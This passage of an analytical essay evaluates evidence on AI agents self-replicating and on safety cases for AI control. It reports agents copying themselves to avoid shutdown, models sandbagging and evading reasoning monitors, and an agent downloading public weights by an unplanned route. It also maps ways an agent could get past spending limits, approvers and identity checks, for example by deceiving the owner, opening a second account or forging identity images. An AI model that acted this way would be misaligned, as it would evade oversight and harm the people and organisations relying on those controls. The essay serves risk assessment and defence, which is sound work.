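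Air and colleagues had conceded much of this in the paper. They list the missing defences and say that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable processors is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, they argue that these barriers won't last because models are getting better at hacking so quickly. They may well be right, but their experiment gives this argument only limited support. The Claude and GPT models were already breaking into the target almost every time, which left little room for improvement. The smaller Qwen models did improve, from 36% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 81% for its successor of the same size, but against a target with no defences. There is better evidence outside the study. For instance, The Decoder mentions that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have found thousands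 of serious, previously unknown flaws in real software.

O'Reilly's point that large transfers are easy to notice may not hold everywhere. Air and colleagues note that such transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI models. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each replication takes with the ten days the median organisation needs to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant. That comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage, because the ten-day median covers intruders of all kinds, few of whom would have moved 119 gigabytes onto each machine they entered. Nobody was monitoring the networks in the experiments, so the tests can't show whether defenders would notice the transfers.

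Palisade also published a simulator of unchecked spread, in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of equally weak targets. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 per round. Twelve hours contains 16 rounds, and 1.81^16 is about 13,000.

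But the copies in the experiment were Qwen models, which succeeded 19% of the time. If the original Opus agent kept making copies at its own rate and those copies replicated at Qwen's rate, there would be about 65 copies after the same 16 rounds. Because growth over many rounds is so sensitive to the success rate, a result from undefended machines is a poor basis for predicting how many copies would exist on defended ones.

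### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

An agent may do well on every component and still fail the whole sequence, because it has to complete every step in the same run. An agent with a 90% chance at each of ten independent steps completes all ten only 35% of the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another study of self-replicating agents, with success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating afterwards with some ready-made tools. Multiplied together, these give an overall rate of about 37%.

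Multiplying the rates works there because each rate covers only runs that passed the previous step. Rates from separate component tasks don't combine as simply. Suppose an agent passes each of two tasks half the time. It passes both 25% of the time if its successes are independent, but 50% of the time if the same runs succeed at both. If success at one task uses up the time or memory needed for the next, the rate could be close to zero.

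Replication can also fail between steps, which testing each step separately would miss. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the target in 30 runs and then had to start a second agent to do the copying, but that agent started in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues report that runs failing after this handover usually did so because the agent filled its context window or a transfer timed out. A better scaffold might fix both problems without changing the model.

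Zhou and Freeman found a similar gap in their work on household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole sequence, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

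The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the objections of critics, who reply that the experiments don't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. This is a fair point about GLM-5.2, which is far too big to run on such devices. Its success is evidence that a model can have the necessary skills, but a model small enough to run on the devices would need those skills too.

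Conversely, an agent can fail some component tests and still pass an end-to-end test, because the testers choose where that test starts and stops. The Fudan and Palisade tests did not include an identity check, so a model that always fails identity checks could still score 100% on them.

An agent may also find a method that the component tasks didn't cover. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out without any hint that the weights it was supposed to copy were publicly available, and downloaded them instead. A model that was bad at moving weights between machines might have succeeded this way.

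Component scores may still be useful for comparing models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 29 tasks that were fairly cheap to run. The tasks covered harmful motives, dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and the three results were multiplied into one score. The paper then tested the models in 400 longer simulated cases. A case counted as a failure of control only if the model achieved the harmful goal and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it.

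The correlation between the scores and the models' average failure rates was 0.84. With only 13 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. The shorter tasks therefore gave a decent idea of which models would fail more often, but they don't give the probability that any particular model could replicate. The longer cases were also simulations.

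### Defences, survival and inclination

Neither the component tasks nor the end-to-end tests measured how agents would do against a well-defended organisation. The UK AI Security Institute's closest evidence comes from a simulated network that an agent has to work through in nine stages. The institute published results for the first three, each tested in isolation. By late 2025 models were increasingly completing the easiest, but their success rates on the other two remained low. Models have improved since, so the figures may not reflect what current models can do, but they still show that a realistic network is much harder to get through than a single weak machine.

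The tests were also short. Fudan stopped its trials after two hours at most, and Palisade ended its chain after less than three, with the last copy still working. RepliBench includes tasks on keeping access to machines, but in a simulated setting. Replication matters most if copies survive for weeks or months while people try to remove them, and none of these studies tested that. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine the relevant capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Palisade's results three months later weaken the claim about combining capabilities in sequence, but they are little evidence against the claims about long periods and real environments.

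Testing whether an agent is inclined to copy itself requires a different design, since an agent that does so on instruction reveals little about what it would do without one. In the self-replication test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the agent manages a real computing service without being told to replicate, and the testers watch whether heavy load or a shortage of resources leads it to start copies of itself. The 2026 edition adds a scenario in which the agent is under persistent threat of termination.

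*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) applies the same approach to more than 20 agents. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models attempted replication under pressure. An operator might want an agent to start some extra copies when demand is high, so the study measures how often agents make too many and how large the excess is. This is closer to measuring poor judgement about resources than a wish to escape.

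Pan and colleagues reported runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. The researchers had arranged for the agent to learn of the plan and had given it a long-term goal that a shutdown would have interrupted. The runs show that an agent can copy itself as a means to another end, but they don't measure how often an agent in ordinary use would have both the reason and the opportunity.

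## What can be concluded when an agent fails a task

Every model that took the UK AI Security Institute's simulated identity check failed it. Concluding from this that the models cannot replicate is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it could not carry out the harmful act even if it tried. AI companies have relied on such arguments for years, mostly without writing them down. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes the companies as implicitly using low benchmark scores to justify safety.

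A safety case makes the reasoning explicit. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and its developer has to show otherwise. To get from a failed task to the conclusion that an agent can't replicate, a developer would need five premises:

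1. Every route to replication requires the task.
2. The test is no harder than the real step.
3. The agent performed at its best.
4. The tested system matches the one in use.
5. Nothing relevant changes before the next test.

If each of the five premises has an independent 90% chance of being true, the argument has only a 59% chance of holding. Even if the argument fails, the agent may be unable to replicate for some other reason. The number of failed attempts also matters. An agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

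The most detailed public template for an inability argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which covers cyberattacks. It divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest scenarios, since a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. Each scenario becomes a set of test tasks, and the developer compares the system's results with those of people of known skill. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it, such as that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the system does badly.

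*Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to write, describes such arguments as good enough for systems with low capabilities but says confidence in them should fall as test results approach a danger threshold. This seems right, because a test of a model far below the threshold can be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion, but near the threshold a small error could change it.

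### Whether every route requires the task

The institute's fault tree is a way to check the first premise. Gates connect the event at the top of the tree to its possible causes below. An AND gate requires all the causes to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. If the causes are independent, the chance of passing an AND gate is the product of their chances, and the chance of passing an OR gate is 1 minus the product of the chances that each cause does *not* occur. The 20 task families at the ends of the tree's branches contain 86 tasks.

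Suppose an agent must obtain its weights, get computing power, install a copy and keep it running. It can get computing power only by renting a server and paying from a bank account, which requires an identity check.

| Step | Chance with one route | Chance with two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | 50% | 50% |
| Rent a server through a bank account | 0% | 0% |
| Rent a server with cryptocurrency | Not available | 70% |
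| Install a working copy | 60% | 60% |
| Keep the copy running | 40% | 40% |
| **Replicate** | **0%** | **8.4%** |

If there is only one way to rent a server, failing the identity check blocks replication, however good the agent is at everything else. Adding a second route puts an OR gate above the two ways of renting a server, which raises the chance of getting computing power to 70%. The agent is no better at identity checks and the test result is still accurate, but the result no longer supports the conclusion that the agent can't replicate. The second route is plausible because models could already make cryptocurrency payments in the institute's 2025 tests.

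To restore the argument, a developer would have to show that the agent fails at least one necessary task on every route. This requires a list of routes and people who are paid to find missing ones. Even then, the list contains only routes that somebody thought of. Some of the Palisade agents downloaded public weights instead of copying them, which the experimenters hadn't planned for. Other people can also complete a step for the agent, for example by opening an account for it or leaking its weights.

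The tree is less useful for showing that an agent *can* replicate, because an agent may pass every component test and still fail the whole sequence. UK AISI points out that the agent would also have to remain undetected throughout. A test of one step cannot fully measure this, because defenders can combine traces from several steps, none of which looked suspicious alone.

Failing a necessary task is more direct evidence about whether an agent can replicate autonomously than passing a list of tasks is, but it is harder to be sure that the failure shows a real inability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task might succeed with more training, a better scaffold or a different prompt. They add that a model just short of several component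 skills might learn them during the task from the material it is working with.

Failed tests can be strong evidence that a model is unable to do a task, despite claims to the contrary. If a model fails an easy task hundreds of times while skilled people try hard to help it, the most likely explanation is that it can't do the task. But the developer has to show that those conditions held.

### Whether the test is harder than the real step

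An agent that fails an easy version of a replication task will probably fail the real one too. Critics usually complain that replication tests are too easy, and the simplification in UK AISI's tasks does make a pass less convincing, but it also makes a failure stronger evidence that the agent is unable to replicate.

However, a test that is easier than reality overall can still be harder in one important respect. It might have a short time limit, lack an ordinary tool, or accept only one method. For example, the Fudan researchers stopped each trial after two hours at most, whereas an agent outside the test could keep trying for days. A bug in the test environment could also make every agent fail.

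To rule this out, testers can ask people of known skill to attempt the task with the same tools and time limit. If competent people fail too, the task may be broken. Testers can also read the failed runs to find out what stopped the agent. Goemans and colleagues recommend such human comparisons, but caution that volunteers in a study don't have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers.

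### Whether the agent did its best

An agent can score badly because the testers used a poor scaffold, because it refused, or because it deliberately underperformed. Better elicitation deals with the first cause. Open refusals are fairly easy to handle. Runs in which a model stops or skips subtasks, as some did in RepliBench, are not evidence that it lacks the ability, so testers should report them separately from runs in which the model tried and failed.

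Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is harder to deal with because the model may hide it. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of sandbagging. No model wrote out an intention to underperform in any of them, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

If the monitor caught every case of sandbagging and the runs were independent, finding none in 2,700 runs would mean the true rate was probably below about 0.11%. If it caught one case in ten, the limit would be 1.1%, and if it caught one in a hundred, the limit would be 11%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closest to the truth for models that sandbag without instruction. When UK AISI instructed models to sandbag, monitors that read the models' output became less accurate as tasks got harder, partly because they confused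 sandbagging with honest mistakes. Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity worked well on small models, but their accuracy also fell when a larger model did a complex task with tools.

The search also relied on models' written reasoning, which has since become less reliable as evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But Transformer reports that Astra mentions being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the outside evaluator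 Apollo Research therefore doubted the value of its own tests.

Testers can look for hidden underperformance by giving the model the same step with a harmless explanation, such as moving a company's service to a new server, and comparing the scores. A model that does much better with the harmless explanation was probably holding back on the original test.

Another check is to train the model further on examples of the task, since a model that is holding back, or sandbagging, should find it hard to do so afterward. Goemans and colleagues recommend this, although in 2024 they considered sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of that time very unlikely to be capable of it. They acknowledge that the training can fail if the examples don't suit the model. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write examples of methods that humans haven't discovered. This is a serious limitation for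 tests of whether a model can find new security flaws, but less so for tests of routine steps such as renting a server, which people do every day.

### Whether the result still applies

A test result applies to a particular model with a particular scaffold, tools and permissions. Ordinary product work, such as adding long-term memory or web access, can produce a system that nobody has tested. Showing that a result applies to a deployed system requires a record of exactly what the testers used, a record of what the company deployed, and an explanation of any difference. No developer can provide this evidence for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain a copy or give it new tools.

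A result also goes out of date. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompting, plus some further training. Once developments exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that buffers are dependable, since a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder ability meant to serve as a warning. A result can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed, for example if a new payment service with no identity check adds a branch to the fault tree.

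### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own deployment and oversight and can use them. In a fault tree, these two abilities would sit below an AND gate. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

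*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They read DeepMind's paper separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked its logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and looked for arguments against the paper's conclusion.

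Test results support DeepMind's claim to the extent that they are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails only 5% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, one failure raises the probability that the model lacks situational awareness to 95%. But if the test also requires persistence and skill with tools, a model with situational awareness might fail half the time, and one failure would then raise the probability only to about 66%.

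The reviewers gave their verdicts in words because they considered numbers too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked either ability in the form that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on the same insight, that the model couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. Most of the stealth tests used the model on its own, although a scaffold, tools and memory might supply some of what it lacked.

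The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, or about a hundred deaths or more. Both cases were also accidents, while much of DeepMind's paper is about scheming. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change, once accepted, can cause severe harm, so a scheming model might need to deceive its overseers only once.

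Three "counter-cases" developed these doubts further. They were meant to show that DeepMind's conclusion did not follow, not that harm would occur.

- **Reliance on evaluations.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and its tests covered only part of what the claim was about. The reviewers also argue that tests of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance when the possible harm is severe. Safety engineers may need to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. To support that figure directly, a tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure.
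- **Reliance on human oversight.** DeepMind had assumed that people would supervise the model at least as well as they supervise employees. It did not say who would review the model's work or who could stop it. A model can work faster than any employee and produce more than people can read.
- **Reliance on testing the product alone.** The results say nothing about whether the company controls later updates, protects its testing software from the model, or would resist commercial pressure to reduce oversight.

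Some of these criticisms would apply to any inability case written today. For instance, no developer can prove the absence of sandbagging. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, in order to counter developer bias, and held the paper to the standard of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one.

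The reviewers also credited DeepMind with making a clear main claim that avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's aims were good. They called the evaluations thoughtful and praised DeepMind for releasing them openly. The case was more explicit about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for deploying a model, and many of the reviewers' objections came from DeepMind's paper.

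### A case that rests mainly on safeguards

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four other researchers tried to use DeepMind's case for a practical decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

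DeepMind's case was a poor fit for RobotCorp. It applied to use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it was arguably not an inability case, because it depended on controls around the model. Its threshold for harm was also far too high for RobotCorp, which counted a single death or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable.

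They therefore rebuilt the case around two sets of safeguards. The first is physical limits on the robot that no software can override, plus independent safety monitoring. The second is meant to catch harmful code before it enters the product. Every change must correspond to an approved request, and several different tools check it. Two people review changes that affect safety, without seeing the agent's explanation during the first review. If the company detects scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws its recent work.

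For the code checks, the case assumes an agent that programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and knows the full review process. This part of the case therefore covers a stated range of capability and doesn't rely on what Gemini 2.5 failed to do in a test. The case keeps DeepMind's inability argument as a third strand, but Barrett and colleagues expect to remove it from later versions. Several objections to the inability argument would defeat the case if it had no other support.

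The new case is still only a plan. Its target is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, but it does not derive that figure, and it lists the evidence for the code checks as "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision the case was meant to support from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more work on the safeguards. The exercise shows how someone could argue for safety without relying on a model's weakness, but it provides no evidence that these safeguards work.

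In the Transformer article, from around the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. Barrett and colleagues now think these arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. As the UK AI Security Institute expected, a case based on safeguards still contains claims about what an agent cannot do. RobotCorp's agent, for example, must not be able to alter the system that checks its code. This claim is much narrower than "the model cannot scheme", and an engineer can enforce it through permissions and inspect the result. Such claims hold only if someone enforces them, however. RobotCorp's case also requires that the agent have no access to the safety case or the review process, and Barrett and colleagues note that so far only a policy prevents this access.

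## How to classify a real safeguard from test results

RobotCorp's plan mixed software-enforced checks with at least one restriction that depends only on a policy. Most real safeguards are mixtures like this, so a planner has to break a safeguard into its parts before deciding whether it is structurally robust or capability-contingent. The following procedure combines existing practices, mainly fault trees and the attacker classes that security planners use, but it is not a published standard.

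1. State what would have to happen for the safeguard to fail, with an amount and a period.
2. List every route by which that could happen.
3. For each route, ask whether anything blocks it other than a task that agents have failed in tests.

If only the agent's weakness blocks a route, the route is capability-contingent. If something else also blocks it, such as a permission or a human approver, that barrier may still depend on the agent's weakness in ways that are easy to miss. Four checks can help reveal this dependence.

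### Four checks on each barrier

The first check is whether the barrier would stop a skilled human expert. If competent people already get past it, it will stop agents only while they are worse than people at the task. This check doesn't require predicting what future models will do. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, asked experts how feasible it would be for different attackers to steal AI companies' research secrets in various ways. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and employees who are easy to deceive. If experts can't get past a barrier, that is weaker evidence that it is robust, particularly for software, since models have already found thousands of flaws that people had missed.

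The planner should also consider that the agent could pay or deceive a person to get help. That person could show a genuine passport, answer a phone call or plug in a cable. If the help would cost only a few hundred dollars, the barrier depends on whether the agent can get the money and find someone willing.

Another check is whether the barrier would survive thousands of attempts, since even a very low success rate adds up. A lockout after five failures helps a great deal if the agent can't start again from another account. Tests can hide this weakness because testers usually cap the computing power an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising those caps changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve.

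Finally, the barrier might weaken if the technology it relies on became much cheaper. A photograph was better proof of identity when a convincing fake took a skilled forger several hours. An attack can become easier in this way even if the agent does not improve.

A barrier that fails any of these checks is contingent. Passing all four doesn't prove that it is robust, because the planner still needs to identify a physical limit, an enforced rule or an accountable institution that should make it hold.

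### RAND's security levels

"A skilled human expert" could mean a talented student or a national intelligence agency, so the planner has to say which. In a report on protecting model weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) offers a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the most capable class of attacker that a system at that level can probably withstand. The resources below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

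| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
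| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

(Insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND groups the two because defending against them costs about the same.)

To decide which protections belong at each level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A protection against a particular method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states.

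The levels are useful because they define the range of attacks that a claim of robustness covers. The claim "our weight storage would probably withstand ten professionals with several months and $1 million" is easier for outsiders to examine and dispute than "our weight storage is secure," and hiring such a team would partly test it.

Claims about the top of the scale are much less certain. Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now sets out requirements for it, some of them far from current practice. Testing is also difficult at this level. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that no commercial service can fully simulate a well-resourced state, and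 that an underfunded or restricted test can give a false sense of security. (Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.)

### What the levels miss about AI agents

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. They don't measure how well a safeguard would stop an agent from earning money or renting servers, and they don't apply to a model whose weights are already public. The feasibility scores describe a single operation at the time of the study, and RAND notes that feasibility may change substantially.

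A more basic problem is that the scale combines skill, staff, money and access into a single ranking, so each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. AI agents don't fit this pattern. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents may have an insider's broad access while working at an outsider's scale, running thousands of probes in parallel. But an agent cannot follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook without human help. A thousand copies of a competent agent would match an SL5 attacker's staff numbers but might have an amateur's budget and no physical presence.

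Some protections may also leave agents out. SL3 requires a programme against insider threats, but *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the US government's rules on such threats refer to "a person" or to personnel. An organisation could have the required programme without applying it to its agents. Pistillo and colleagues are right that this gap exists, but their description of the risk from AI insiders as "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one seems too strong, given the differences in scale and physical access.

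For an AI agent, a planner should specify the agent's access, number of attempts and amount of human help as well as the security level. A claim might cover agents with the skill of an SL3 attacker, an ordinary user's permissions, up to 10,000 attempts a month and one paid helper.

### A spending limit on an agent's cloud account

Suppose a company gives an agent a cloud account for data analysis and sets a spending limit of $1,000 a month. The agent has never exceeded the limit in tests, and the company wants to know whether it can rely on the limit when it switches to a more capable model.

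The planner might define failure as the agent obtaining more than $1,200 worth of computing in a month without approval. The extra $200 allows for delays in billing. A narrower definition, such as "the account's bill exceeds $1,200", would miss computing the agent obtained through a different account.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a spending limit that Google enforces by keeping a running estimate of the cost and refusing new requests once the estimate exceeds the limit. The alerts-only budgets in Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* send emails by default, so they stop nothing unless somebody acts.

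The ledger is an enforced rule because it sits on the provider's machines, where the agent cannot edit it, and works the same way however clever the agent is. Making thousands of requests only brings the agent to the limit sooner.

The main weakness is that enforcement, as Google warns, is not instantaneous. Google finishes requests already in progress and bills the customer for any excess. The overrun can be as large as the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. If the delay were three hours (an invented figure), an agent spending $50 an hour would overrun by $150, which is within the allowance, but one spending $500 an hour would overrun by $1,500. A more capable agent may be able to use many more machines at once, so the ledger is structurally robust only if a separate quota limits the rate of spending.

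The planner also has to check what the limit covers. Google's cap applies to one service in one project, and the four eligible services don't include ordinary virtual machines. An agent with permission to start those machines could exceed $1,200 without any special skill. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has been introducing a limit that covers a whole project and stops all its resources. Even that limit is set in dollars, so if the price of computing halves, $1,000 will run twice as many copies of a model.

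Project owners can raise or remove an AWS limit at any time, and Microsoft lets customers remove the limit on Azure subscriptions that come with free credit. If the agent works with the owner's permissions, the limit is no stronger than a written instruction, so it belongs to neither class. If the agent lacks those permissions, an enforced rule stops it from changing the limit directly, but it may still persuade or trick the owner into raising or removing it.

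That route is capability-contingent. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could deceive employees, so the barrier fails the first check. It may also fail under many attempts, because Gekker and colleagues expect people who must approve many requests from agents to tire and approve them automatically. A second AI agent would be a poor substitute for the human approver, since models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots.

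One mistaken approval can have a large effect, because once an owner lifts Google's cap by hand, it stays off for the rest of that month unless the owner also sets a higher amount. The approval process would be more robust if a second person had to approve each increase using the provider's own figures and nobody could raise the limit above a fixed ceiling.

The limit does not cover computing that the agent obtains elsewhere, such as through a second account. Within the company, a new project may start without a limit, because Google's caps cannot cover a whole organisation. The company can prevent this by enforcing a rule that denies the agent permission to create projects.

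Opening an account with another provider is harder to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench includes a simulated AWS sign-up with email and text-message verification, and models generally did well on such tasks. An agent without a payment method might still fail, but a human helper could supply one. If only the agent's inability to sign up or pay prevents it from opening an account, the safeguard is contingent on the agent's weakness.

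**Flaws in the billing software.** Like other large software, a billing system is safe only while its flaws are hard to find, so this route is also contingent. The provider has a strong reason to compare its bills with the actual use of its machines, because it loses money when they differ. An audit could limit the loss only if it happened before the agent had used much more than $1,200 of computing.

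### The weakest route

At any level of capability, the chance that a safeguard fails is at least the agent's chance of success by the easiest route around it, and at most the sum of the agent's chances across all routes. Along a single route, the agent must pass every barrier, so its chance of success cannot exceed its chance of passing the hardest one. These limits hold whether or not the outcomes are independent.

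One robust barrier can therefore close a route, but a safeguard is robust only if every route is closed. The table applies this to the spending limit, using invented yearly figures for an agent trying to get past it. The assumptions are that a quota limits the rate of spending, that the cap covers every service the agent can use, that the agent has no owner permissions and, for the last row only, that the routes are independent.

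| Route | Class | Current agents | More capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger acts too late or miscounts | Structurally robust | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Owner raises the limit after deception | Capability-contingent | 2% | 40% |
| Second account | Capability-contingent | 5% | 60% |
| Flaw in the billing software | Capability-contingent | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Any route** | **Capability-contingent** | **7.5%** | **77%** |

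A perfect ledger would leave the bottom-right figure at 77%. Reducing the second-account route to 1% would lower it to 44%, and also reducing deception of the owner to 1% would lower it to about 7%. The company should therefore work on those two routes first, although most people would think of the ledger as the spending limit.

RAND makes the same point about model weights. Even if an organisation guards its main copy extremely well, a thief can still steal a less secure one. Extra spending on one type of defence doesn't compensate for a gap in another.

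### The cost of getting it wrong

Calling a contingent control robust is dangerous because people stop checking it. The company in the example might install a better model, keep the same account and not repeat the tests because the limit had not changed. It might also have dropped other safeguards that seemed unnecessary.

The opposite error, calling a robust control contingent, wastes money and restricts useful work. The company would keep retesting a ledger that was never likely to fail, and might neglect the second-account route. The waste can be considerable at higher security levels. RAND says SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and its experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access to weights needs to fall to the low tens.

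Whether to treat a control as contingent depends partly on how much harm each possible error would do. Let p be the probability that the control is contingent, L the expected loss from wrongly relying on it, and M the loss from taking unnecessary precautions if it is robust. Treating the control as contingent has the lower expected loss when pL is greater than (1 − p)M, or equivalently when p is greater than M/(L + M).

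Suppose the precautions cost $50,000 and wrongly relying on the limit would cost $5 million. The precautions are worth buying if the chance that the limit is contingent exceeds about 1%. For a small experimental account where the likely loss is $2,000, the threshold is about 96%, and the company should probably accept the risk. But if an agent could use the extra computing to run copies of itself beyond anyone's control, the bill would be a very poor estimate of L.

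## Identity and payment checks

In the spending-limit example, the easiest way round the limit was to open a second account with another provider. An identity check or a bank card requirement may be all that prevents an agent from doing this. Some parts of a know-your-customer check would stop much more capable agents than other parts would.

### What happens when a customer opens an account

Business Standard's *How generative AI is weakening digital trust in financial services sector* describes how people open bank accounts online. The customer uploads a picture of an identity document and takes a selfie or records a short video. The bank's software checks whether the document looks genuine and whether its photo matches the customer's face, and a "liveness" test checks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. The bank also screens the customer's name against lists, such as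 those of people under sanctions. Once the account is open, the bank monitors payments for signs of crime and can freeze the money if it finds any.

A US bank is legally required to form a reasonable belief that it knows who its customer is, but it can largely choose how, for example by comparing a selfie with a passport. If forgers learn to defeat that method, the bank still has the same duty, and it risks breaking the law if it keeps using the method.

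| Part of the check | What it depends on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Document picture | Whether a forged image looks genuine | Capability-contingent |
| Face match and liveness test | Whether a generated face looks real | Capability-contingent |
| Screening | Whether the name is on a list | Neither, against invented names |
| Monitoring of payments | Whether the account's activity looks unusual | Mostly capability-contingent |
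| Freezing the money | The bank's control of its own ledger | Structurally robust |
| The bank's liability | A regulator's power over the bank | Structurally robust, but slow |

Screening does little against an agent that uses an invented identity, because an invented person is not on any list. The effectiveness of monitoring is harder to judge. An agent that receives a few payments and rents some servers each month could look much like a small software company, and a more capable agent would presumably be better at making its activity look ordinary.

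A bank can freeze an account however skilled the agent is, but somebody has to decide to do it. If an agent spends $200 a day and the bank takes 30 days to notice, the agent will already have spent $6,000. Freezing still limits what each false account is worth, even if every agent can pass the selfie check.

### The simulated check and the evidence since

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that would satisfy a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system. All seven models failed in spring 2025. Many tried to draw the card with basic graphics software, and the results were far too crude. Others used image generators or combined the two methods. The failures seem to have come largely from poor images, so the institute expected later models to do better.

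UK AISI's December 2025 trends report names KYC checks among the skills it tests but gives no separate score for them. Most of the evidence on what has happened since therefore comes from human criminals using AI tools:

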